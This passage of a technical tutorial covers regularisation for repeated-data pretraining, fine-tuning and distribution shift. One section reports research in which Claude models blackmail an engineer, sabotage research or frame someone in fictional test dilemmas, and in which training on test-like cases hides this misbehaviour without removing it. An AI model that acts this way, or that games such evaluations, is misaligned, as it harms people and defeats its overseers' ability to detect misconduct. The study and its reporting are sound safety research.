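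If the training program records the loss on each batch just before updating the weights on it, the loss recorded during the first pass is a fair estimate of the loss on new text, because no earlier update has used that batch. The generalisation gap is close to zero, and an update that helps on the batch is likely to help on other text. By the second pass, earlier updates have already fitted the weights to each batch, so the recorded loss underestimates the loss on new text, and part of each update goes into memorising particular sentences.

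Even a single pass contains some repetition, because web pages copy one another and developers often repeat their best sources on purpose.

The shortage of text is growing. *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues) cites estimates that each year web text grows by about 3% while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. Specialised fields and most languages other than English are already short of text.

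### Dropout in single-pass and repeated training

Whether dropout helps a language model depends on how often the model sees the same text. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained models in a single pass through the data with drop rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. They used a BERT model, which fills in hidden words, trained on 10 billion tokens, and two Pythia models, which predict the next token, with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights. The models without dropout had the lowest loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. On the 1.4-billion-weight model, a rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also made results worse, although early dropout had slightly helped small image networks.

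Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023) tested dropout with and without repeated training data in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*. They trained T5 models, which also fill in hidden words, for the same number of steps on either 34 billion tokens seen once or 134 million tokens seen 256 times. The table gives the smallest model's accuracy at predicting hidden words in new text.

| Training text | No dropout | Dropout |
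|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens, one pass | 64.5% | 63.6% |
| 134 million tokens, 256 passes | 61.7% | 62.9% |

Dropout lowered the score by 0.9 points when the text was new and raised it by 1.2 when the text was repeated, which recovered less than half of the 2.8 points lost to repetition. Starting dropout after the first 32,000 of 524,000 training steps worked about as well and avoided slowing early learning. The largest model, with 2.8 billion weights, needed a higher dropout rate of 0.2 or 0.3.

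Xue and colleagues also tested whether higher-quality text would prevent the damage from repetition. Repeated training on a small part of Wikipedia reduced performance on a later question-answering task about as much as repeated training on ordinary web pages. Adding weight decay to dropout made training fail, so they advised using dropout alone, though later work reversed that advice.

### Very strong weight decay

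Kim and colleagues gave their models 200 million tokens of web text and as much computation as they could use. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, training for too many epochs or using too many weights raised the loss on new text. Their model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than the one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of epochs for each. The best loss from this recipe was 3.75.

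They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together for each size of model.

| Weights | Best epochs with the usual decay | Best decay | Best epochs with that decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 8 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 8 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |

A weight decay of 3.2 is very strong. Under the AdamW update described earlier, with a learning rate of 0.001, a weight that gets no gradient would halve in about 220 steps, compared with about 6,900 steps for a decay of 0.1. At 3.2, the model can keep only features that many batches support.

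With this tuning, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the four sizes:

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of weights in billions. The curve puts the 1.4-billion-weight model at about 3.47, and 3.43 is the predicted loss of an infinitely large model. The prediction is uncertain because the curve has three adjustable constants and only four points to fit. Repeating the runs with three seeds moved the estimate by at most 0.02.

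Averaging several models helped more than enlarging one. Three models of 300 million weights, averaged together, did better than the 3.43 predicted for a single infinitely large model. The best models in the ensemble were slightly overfitted. They were trained with twice the epochs and half the weight decay that worked best for a single model, which agrees with the earlier finding that ensembles need less regularisation.

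Kim and colleagues converted these improvements into amounts of text by asking how much the usual recipe would need to reach the same loss.

| Recipe | Measured | Extrapolated to unlimited size |
|---|---|---|
| One model, strong decay | 2.09 times the text (1.4 billion weights) | 2.29 times (loss 3.43) |
| Ensemble, strong decay | 3.75 times the text (five models of 1.4 billion weights) | 5.17 times (loss 3.17) |

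The "five times the data" figure quoted from this work is therefore an extrapolation, and the largest measured gain is 3.75 times. The measured gains also depend on a curve fitted to the losses of models trained with the usual recipe on up to 1.6 billion tokens.

An ensemble is slow to use, so Kim and colleagues trained a single model of 300 million weights on a mixture of the original text and new text generated by an ensemble of eight models. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

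### Hiding part of the input

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, confirmed the effect of strong decay on 100 million tokens. Retuning the training of a 257-million-weight model with strong decay lowered its loss from 3.88 to 3.42. (The losses in these studies are not comparable with one another, because the set-ups differ.)

Xu and colleagues also re-examined earlier findings that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden tokens, cope better with repeated text than ordinary language models. They got the same result with the usual weight decay, where the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42, so most of the apparent advantage had come from a badly regularised baseline.

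Still, hiding tokens might help an ordinary model. Their method, masked-input regularisation, works as follows.

1. Compute the usual next-token loss on a passage.
2. Copy the passage and replace a random share of its tokens with a blank marker.
3. Compute the loss again on the copy, with the true tokens as the targets.
4. Add the second loss, multiplied by a constant, to the first.

A model that has memorised a passage can predict each next word from the exact words before it. Hiding some of those words during training prevents this, so the model has to rely on patterns that still hold when words are missing. No words are hidden when the trained model is used.

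The method lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-weight model from 3.347 to 3.317 when added to strong decay. The gain was only about 0.006 for a 72-million-weight model, but the loss fell at every size and with all five seeds. The method also lowered the loss on computer code without retuning. Xu and colleagues estimate that the benefit is equivalent to training on about 1.3 times as much text. Each step needs two passes through the network, so the method makes sense only when text is scarcer than computing time.

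### What a repeated token is worth

The number of worthwhile passes over a text depends on how quickly the text loses value when repeated. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this by comparing training on repeated text with training on fresh text. If two passes over a billion tokens reach the same loss as one pass over 1.9 billion, each token in the second pass is worth 0.9 of a fresh one.

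Training on the same text a second time was between 0.87 and 1.02 times as useful as training on the same amount of fresh text, so it did almost no harm. With up to 20 training tokens per weight, counting repeats, the average repeated token became half as useful as a fresh one after four or five epochs. With 300 tokens per weight, this took about ten epochs.

They also fitted a formula for the cost of repetition, compared with training on the same total amount of fresh text:

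extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = extra epochs × weights / unique tokens

The loss here is in bits per byte, meaning it is calculated with base-2 logarithms and averaged over bytes of text instead of tokens. For a model with 300 million weights trained on a billion unique tokens, four epochs give z = 0.9 and an extra loss of about 0.018, while sixteen epochs give z = 4.5 and an extra loss of about 0.10.

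The formula also explains why earlier studies seemed to conflict over whether large models tolerate repetition. If the model grows while the amount of text stays the same, z rises and the best number of epochs falls. On a billion tokens, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion. If the amount of text grows in step with the model, z and the best number of epochs stay the same.

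Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found a similar penalty in their own models. Using a weight decay of 1.0 instead of 0.1 cut the penalty by about 70%. For 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of computation, they trained the models that were optimal under their formula and under two older ones. The model from their own formula, with 2.2 billion weights trained for three epochs, reached a loss of about 2.88. The model from a 2023 formula by Muennighoff and colleagues, with 950 million weights trained for seven epochs, reached about 2.96. The 2023 formula cannot represent a loss that rises with repetition, and Kim and colleagues note that Muennighoff and colleagues had left most of the overfitted runs out of the fit.

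### Batch size and the order of the text

The studies above kept the batch size fixed. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, tuned it along with the learning rate, decay and number of epochs, on a billion tokens. The table gives the best loss on new text, with batch size measured in sequences of 4,096 tokens.

| Weights | Batch of 512 | Batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 153 million | 3.416 | 3.332 |
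| 474 million | 3.136 | 3.093 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.124 | 2.977 |

Tripling the weights from 474 million to 1.5 billion improved results by 0.116 with the small batch but hardly at all with the large one. Late in training, the large-batch run had a lower training loss but a higher validation loss than the small-batch run, so it was overfitting. Min argues that the noisier gradients of small batches act as a regulariser. Reducing the batch further to 16 sequences made results worse.

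The order of the text matters as well. Some programs cut the text into sequences once and show the same sequences in every epoch. Min compared this with shuffling the sequences, and with shuffling the documents and cutting them again each epoch. For the largest model with batches of 512, the losses were 3.205, 3.124 and 3.064 respectively. With batches of 64, they were 3.011, 2.977 and 2.971. Chai and Xiong found that a bad order had a far larger effect. Finishing all the repeats of one part of the text before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

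Min also got a small gain from applying weight decay to the embeddings, which many recipes exempt, and from sharing embeddings between input and output. With these changes and fresh sequences each epoch, the largest model reached 2.946 and kept improving for 32 epochs instead of 20.

Training with small batches can be slow because they limit how many processors can share the work. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion weights, trained this way on 10 trillion tokens, could take more than 20 years to reach its best loss.

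### An open contest on 100 million tokens

qlabs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a competition in which entrants train on the same 100 million tokens and the lowest validation loss wins. The baseline model has 2.7 billion parameters and reaches a validation loss of 3.402 with a weight decay of 1.6 and a dropout rate of 0.1. Without strong regularisation, a model half that size had done better than the larger one. qlabs also found that adding dropout to weight decay helped, contrary to the advice of Xue and colleagues.

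Averaging eight copies of the baseline lowered the loss to 3.264. By April 2026, the record without a tight time limit was 3.001, set by a larger ensemble with many changes to the architecture. That ensemble took 68 hours on four machines, compared with 47 minutes on one machine for the baseline.

In March 2026, qlabs reported that an ensemble trained on 100 million tokens matched a standard model trained on a billion, a tenfold gain in data efficiency. Changes to the architecture and optimiser account for part of this gain, so it can't all be credited to regularisation. The contest also picks its winners by validation loss, so improvements as small as 3.278 to 3.276 may be partly luck.

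### Disagreements, and where to start

The studies disagree most about how strong weight decay should be. Kim and colleagues needed a weight decay of 3.2 for their larger models, while Min found 0.3 best at the best batch size. But Kim's largest model had seven weights for every unique token, compared with 1.5 for Min's. Min reports that decay matters more when there is less text or batches are larger.

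They also disagree about how large a model is worth training. For 500 million tokens, Chai and Xiong's formula predicts the lowest loss at 164 million weights. The best model that Lovelace and colleagues trained on that much text had 2.2 billion weights, and Kim's team still saw improvement at 1.4 billion weights on 200 million tokens. Part of the difference is probably that Chai and Xiong used the same training recipe for every size, although larger models need stronger regularisation to benefit from their extra capacity. Nobody has compared the recipes directly.

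All these models are small. The largest has 2.8 billion weights, and the repeated text never exceeds a few billion tokens, whereas DeepMind trained its Chinchilla model on 1.4 trillion tokens back in 2022. Whether the same settings suit models of that scale is an open question. For a small model, the results suggest these starting points:

- For a single pass, use no dropout and a decay of about 0.1.
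- For two to four passes, shuffle the documents each epoch and change little else.
- For more passes, or a model with more weights than unique tokens, search decays from 0.3 to 3.2 together with the learning rate and the number of epochs. Try smaller batches, and a drop rate of 0.1 against zero.
- If computing time is left over, train an ensemble and distil it into one model.

### Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples

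Fine-tuning usually trains a model repeatedly on very little text. If 5,000 examples contain 500 tokens each, a model with 8 billion weights has 3,200 weights for every token in the dataset. The model has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining, so a short run can work well, but in a long run it will memorise the examples.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 32 billion weights on four customer tasks, mostly with 5,000 examples each. Validation loss began to rise after about two epochs. Further training did not improve the answers, and the models became worse at following general instructions. More examples lowered the loss, but training for more than about two epochs was still not worthwhile.

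*Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* (2026) describes the same pattern on 1,458 examples. Validation loss reached its minimum of about 0.92 after two or three epochs, then rose by more than 46% while training loss approached zero.

O'Neill and colleagues used unusually clean data, because an evaluator had checked every example and the model had revised the ones that failed. With noisier examples, the best stopping point may come even sooner, because in later epochs the model would also fit the mistakes.

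Early stopping can end a run before its learning-rate schedule is complete. With the best learning rate, a schedule that lowered the rate smoothly to the end beat a constant rate in all six comparisons, by 0.045 on average. A team can therefore compare complete schedules of one, two and three epochs instead of stopping a longer run early. Validation loss is a reasonable way to choose between these runs, because within one model and recipe a lower loss went with better answers. It did not work for comparing different families of models.

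### Learning rates and low-rank updates

Low-rank fine-tuning, often called LoRA, does not prevent overfitting, even though it trains few weights. A rank-32 correction memorised the 1,458 examples above.

The restriction lowers accuracy only slightly. In O'Neill's tests, full fine-tuning had a lower or equal validation loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement while training 3% to 13% as many weights. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports a wider difference on classifying unsafe prompts, with 84.6% accuracy for full fine-tuning and 82.6% for LoRA over 15 seeds each. The learning rates may explain this difference, because the LoRA runs used four times their best rate. That lowered LoRA's validation score by 3.4 points, while the same mistake lowered full fine-tuning's by only 0.2.

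No single learning rate is best for all LoRA training. Software usually multiplies the correction by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a setting, so it is more useful to compare learning rate × α/r than the learning rate alone.

- O'Neill and colleagues found a learning rate of 0.001 best for every size of model, with α = 32 and r = 64. The product is 0.0005.
- In *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026), most of the best runs had a product of 0.0000125, with a learning rate of 0.00005, α = 8 and r = 32.

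The two products differ by a factor of 40, so a learning rate copied from another project may be far off. A search from 0.00003 to 0.001, multiplying the rate by about three each time, covers both results. For full fine-tuning, the best rates were 0.00003 in O'Neill's tests and 0.000005 on the unsafe prompts. Tuning the rate matters more than choosing between versions of LoRA. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), the versions reached similar accuracy once the rate was tuned for each one.

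### Mixing in other text

Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can erode a model's other abilities, because nothing in the data trains the model to keep them. Mixing in general text helps preserve those abilities and also spaces out repeats of the narrow examples.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, continued pretraining language models on a mix of general text and 100 million tokens of mathematics. When they fixed the total at 5 billion tokens, each extra pass through the mathematics replaced some general text, and accuracy on mathematics problems kept rising up to 30 passes, the most they tried at that total. In longer runs, accuracy peaked at about 50 passes and then fell sharply as the validation loss rose.

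Fifty passes is far more than the two or three that suit ordinary fine-tuning. The mathematics collection was much larger than a typical fine-tuning set, which probably slowed memorisation. The general text in between probably slowed it too, but the experiment did not separate the two effects.

Wang and colleagues also found that the loss on predictable tokens fell to almost zero and stayed there, while the loss on unpredictable tokens fell and then rose. Their regulariser hides only predictable tokens in the input. It is weak at first and strengthens around the point where overfitting would begin. It delayed the decline in performance for longer than weight decay or ordinary dropout did. They applied it only to the mathematics, not to the general text.

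### Training on cases like the test

A fine-tuned model can also pass its test without learning behaviour that carries over to other situations. Anthropic had this problem when it tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In the test, the model has a goal and can pursue it unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

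In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across the three kinds of dilemma.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind, with answers that discuss ethics and values | 29 million | 3% |
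| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

On this test alone, the last two rows are equally good. In a separate automated audit of many other situations, training on the test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included test-like dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

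The test no longer worked as a held-out test set. The training dilemmas had the same structure as the test dilemmas, so a model could score well by learning to recognise that structure. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it.

In the advice data, unlike in the test, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. That difference was not enough on its own, because the misbehaviour rate was 19% without the last step of preparing the data and 1% with it. In that step, a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why.

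The researchers also trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well, without any examples of the desired behaviour in conversation. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, but these rates are not comparable with the table because the starting model was different. Making ordinary safety exercises more varied by adding descriptions of software tools also reduced misbehaviour, even though the exercises did not need the tools.

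In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models, each on documents discussing a different specification of how the model should behave, and then fine-tuned them on identical examples. The models ended up with different values. The examples fitted more than one set of values, just as adult scans leave open how a model should read children's scans, and the earlier documents determined which set each model learned.

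A team that fine-tunes on narrow data should keep at least one test that differs in kind from the training examples, and never use it to decide what data to add. If the model's score rises on a test that resembles the training data but not on this one, more examples of the same kind are unlikely to help.

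## Making a network work on data unlike its training data

Weight decay, early stopping and other regularisers can narrow the generalisation gap while leaving the shift gap unchanged or widening it. Which remedy helps depends on the kind of shift. In the best-studied kind, a shortcut the network learned in training stops working on the new data.

### A strong penalty with the wrong objective

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study how networks perform on data unlike their training data. Its training set has 4,795 images, 95% of which show a bird on its usual background. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 images.

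A pretrained ResNet-50 was fine-tuned with the usual weight penalty and then with one 10,000 times stronger. Average test accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. With the usual penalty, the network fitted every training image, partly by memorising the exceptions. The stronger penalty prevented this, so the network misclassified some training images. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and misclassifying all 56 waterbirds on land lowers average training accuracy by only 1.2 points.

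Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest average loss, so a group of 56 images matters as much as a group of 3,498. Each group is a combination of label and suspected shortcut, which gives four groups on Waterbirds. The program gives each group a weight and repeats three steps.

1. Compute each group's average loss on the batch.
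2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(s × its loss), where s is a small number such as 0.01, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
3. Update the network using the weighted sum of the group losses.

If two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 1.0 and 0.2, the harder group has 98% of the weight after 500 steps.

The table gives test accuracy on three datasets. CelebA is the set of celebrity photographs described earlier, in which blond men are the rarest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. In MultiNLI, the network decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and it can use words such as "never" as a shortcut for predicting "contradiction".

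| Dataset and regulariser | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual settings | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, usual settings | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
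| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, usual settings | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. It made no difference on CelebA at the usual settings, because a network that fits every training example perfectly already minimises both. This does not explain why it gained 17 points on Waterbirds at the same settings. Group DRO worked much better with regularisation that prevented a perfect fit. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but a stronger penalty did not.

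Networks still overfit small groups more than large ones. In the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO and the strong penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy on the smallest group and 1.0 point below on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group, which has 56 examples, and 0.03 to that of the largest. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

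A simpler method samples every group equally often. With the regularisers tuned for each method, equal sampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training, while group DRO did 11 points better.

Group DRO can be unstable early in training, when the network still performs poorly on every group. Yadav and colleagues kept the group weights equal for the first two epochs, and removing this warm-up lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by about 4.8 points.

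Published comparisons between such methods need care because papers can report different results for the same baseline. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty to the worst-group loss that discourages the last layer from using features that separate backgrounds within a class. The paper reports 91.2% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group for this method and 78.6% for group DRO. That group DRO result is 13 points below the one Sagawa's team reported, so the new method's apparent lead depends on which of the two is used.

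### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that retraining the last layer on a small validation set with group labels can be enough, because a network that relies on a shortcut has often also learned the core feature.

A network trained on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird had its usual background had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4%. The same network reached 94% on birds against plain grey, compared with 95.5% for a network trained only on grey backgrounds. It could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

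1. Train the network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Take held-out examples with equal numbers from each group, and record the values that enter the last layer.
3. Fit a new last layer to those values by logistic regression, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that sets many of them to zero.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
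|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The examples in step 2 should be new to the network. Reusing training data gave clearly worse results.

Retraining the last layer can only reweight features that reach it. In one synthetic test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit always agreed with the label, the researchers could not reliably recover the photograph's class from the last layer's inputs. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, also found that networks sometimes discard useful features before the last layer. They fitted the new classifier to features selected from every layer, which improved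 worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Remedies for a shortcut nobody has labelled

Often nobody knows what the shortcut is, so nobody can label the groups. When that happens, the simplest thing to try is raising the learning rate. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks with a range of learning rates on data with shortcuts. Higher rates gave better accuracy on test data where the shortcut no longer worked, both in small networks and in a vision transformer.

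Their explanation is that a network first learns the shortcut, and large steps then quickly enlarge its logits, so it becomes confidently wrong about the exceptions. With two labels and 2.5% exceptions, when the logits differ by 1, the loss is 1.31 on an exception and 0.31 on any other example, so the exceptions account for about 10% of the total loss. When the logits differ by 5, the losses are 5.01 and 0.007, so the exceptions account for 95% of the total and most of the gradient pushes against the shortcut.

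High learning rates did as well as or better than weight penalties and sharpness-aware training, and combining high learning rates with weight penalties sometimes worked better still. Training diverges if the rate is too high, and choosing the rate requires some data where the shortcut fails.

Another remedy is whitening, which transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and have the same variance. This removes weight decay's preference for features that vary a lot. If a shortcut varies five times as much as the core feature, the core feature needs a weight five times as large to have the same effect, and the penalty on that weight is 25 times as large. The same preference was useful in the earlier example of the two thermometers, where it suppressed noise.

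Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, whitened the inputs to the last layer before refitting it. Worst-group accuracy rose by 13.5 points on Waterbirds and improved on CelebA, but did not change significantly on MultiNLI. Whitening helps only if the shortcut is among the high-variance features, and negation words, the shortcut in MultiNLI, may not be. It can also inflate noise when there are nearly as many features as examples, so the researchers adjusted their variance estimates to limit this.

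Removing training examples can also weaken a shortcut, because the network may learn most of it from a few examples. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, drew a line through 100 training images from one CIFAR-10 class, then tested whether the network mistook images of another class for that class when they had the line. The network came to rely heavily on the line when the marked images were those whose objects were hardest to recognise, but marking the easiest ones had little effect. They therefore remove a small part of the training data that includes hard images containing the shortcut.

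A shortcut can do harm even when it is uncommon in the training data. In another test, glasses appeared in 10% of the training photographs of men and in none of the women's, and the classifier did much worse on women with glasses. Many methods look for exceptions to the shortcut among the examples a network misclassifies early in training, but this did not work even when half the men wore glasses.

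Fazla and Hashemi go further and keep only a tenth of the training data. They first train a network that gives extra weight to examples that are easy for it, so that it learns mostly the shortcut, and then a second network that learns what the first missed. They keep examples that are hard for the first network, which are mostly exceptions to the shortcut, and fill any remaining places with examples that vary in difficulty for the second. Ordinary training on this tenth gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 81.2% with the full dataset. On coloured digits, where colour was the shortcut, the figures were 83.4% and 56.6%.

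Pruning training data without regard to shortcuts can leave a network with very low accuracy on its worst group. Training on a random tenth of the coloured digits gave a worst-group accuracy of 1.8%, and training on the easiest tenth, as ranked by a standard score, gave 0%.

Another option is to extract a smaller network from the trained one. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) takes this approach and reports competitive worst-group accuracy without group labels, even for validation.

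| Method | Group labels for training data | Group labels for validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO or equal sampling | Every example | Yes |
| Last-layer retraining | None | Yes, for a balanced set |
| High learning rate | None | Useful for choosing the rate |
| Whitening | None | None |
| Selecting a tenth of the data | None | None |
| Extracting a smaller network | None | None |

Checking whether even the last three methods worked requires a test set with group labels. Kirichenko's team argues that anyone with such labels should use some of them to fit the model, as well as to tune it.

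### Corruptions and changes of style

Noise, bad weather or a different drawing style changes an image but not its label. Data augmentation suits this kind of shift because a program can imitate many such changes, but training on one type of corruption can make the network less accurate on another.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, studied training on images with added random noise and training on images with small changes chosen to fool the network. Both methods make a network rely less on fine detail. They improved accuracy on noisy and blurred images but reduced it on images with fog or low contrast, which alter broad patterns. Training on images changed to fool the network reduced accuracy on foggy CIFAR-10 images from 85.7% to 55.3%.

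More varied alterations reduce this problem. AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues introduced in 2019, makes several altered copies of an image, each with a short random chain of operations. It averages the copies with random weights and blends the result with the original. A term in the training loss penalises differences between the network's predictions for the original and its mixtures. DeepAugment alters each image by passing it through an image-processing network with randomly distorted weights.

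Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) compared these methods on a ResNet-50 in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. ImageNet-C contains images with 15 kinds of corruption, and its score is the network's error relative to that of AlexNet, an old network whose score is set to 100. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Lower is better in every column.

| Training | ImageNet error | ImageNet-C score | ImageNet-R error |
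|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 76.7 | 63.9% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 65.3 | 58.9% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 60.4 | 57.8% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 24.2% | 53.6 | 53.2% |
| Pretraining on ten times the data | 22.4% | 65.8 | 62.8% |

Pretraining helped about as much as AugMix on corruptions but hardly at all on renditions. None of the methods helped substantially on clothing photographs in which the size, viewpoint or visibility of the garment changed. A method's good score on one kind of shift is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another.

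Stylised training images keep an object's shape but replace its texture with that of a painting. Kirichenko and colleagues report that adding them to ordinary images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.8% to 45.7% and on ImageNet-R from 23.8% to 27.6%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.0% to 74.6%. Retraining only the last layer on the same mixture gave 40.7% on ImageNet-C and 27.2% on ImageNet-R. This recovered most of the ImageNet-R gain but little of the ImageNet-C gain, which seems to depend on changing the earlier layers. These scores are not comparable with those in the table because the two studies scored the tests differently.

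### Too few kinds of case

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of narrow training data in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent learns by trial and error to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could choose how many to train on. They trained each agent for 256 million steps on a set of between 100 and 16,000 levels, then tested it on levels it had never played.

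Agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and there was still a noticeable gap between training and test performance with 16,000. All agents trained for the same number of steps, so an agent trained on 100 levels had as much experience as the others but saw little variety.

The researchers then tested regularisers on agents trained on 500 levels. A weight penalty, dropout, augmentation, batch normalisation and more random actions each improved results on new levels. Combining the weight penalty, augmentation and batch normalisation was only slightly better than using one of them, which suggests they address much the same cause. For a team with narrow data, one or two well-tuned regularisers are probably enough, and collecting new kinds of case is a better use of further effort.

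Training on more levels does not prepare an agent for changes in something that was the same in all of them. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels and then moved the coin. The agents still played skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Reaching the end and reaching the coin had earned the same reward throughout training. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made this failure much rarer.

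### New domains

A domain is a source of data with distinct characteristics, such as photographs, sketches or one hospital's scans. Domain generalisation methods train on several domains and try to learn features that work equally well in a new one. Many papers have reported gains from these methods, but they used different networks and amounts of tuning.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test bed for comparing methods meant to help networks work on data unlike their training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method the same pretrained network, the same augmentation and the same number of random settings to try. They used seven datasets and held out one domain at a time for testing. When they chose settings using validation data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 66.6% accuracy and the best of the special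 methods 67.5%.

The comparison also showed that results depend heavily on the validation data. Choosing settings by accuracy on the test domain gives higher accuracy than a team could expect in practice, because the team would have no labels from a new domain.

*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021), a general regulariser, did better than the specialised methods. It averages the weights from every step over a stretch of training chosen by validation loss. On DomainBed's seven datasets, excluding the two made from handwritten digits, its accuracy averaged 66.9%, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training in DomainBed's results.

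Broader training data can help far more. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Without any training on ImageNet labels, CLIP matched a standard ResNet-101's accuracy on ImageNet, at 76.2%. It scored 88.9% on ImageNet-R, compared with 37.7% for the ResNet, and 60.2% on sketches, compared with 25.2%. CLIP's training data probably included many drawings and cartoons, so these test images differed less from its training data than from the ResNet's.

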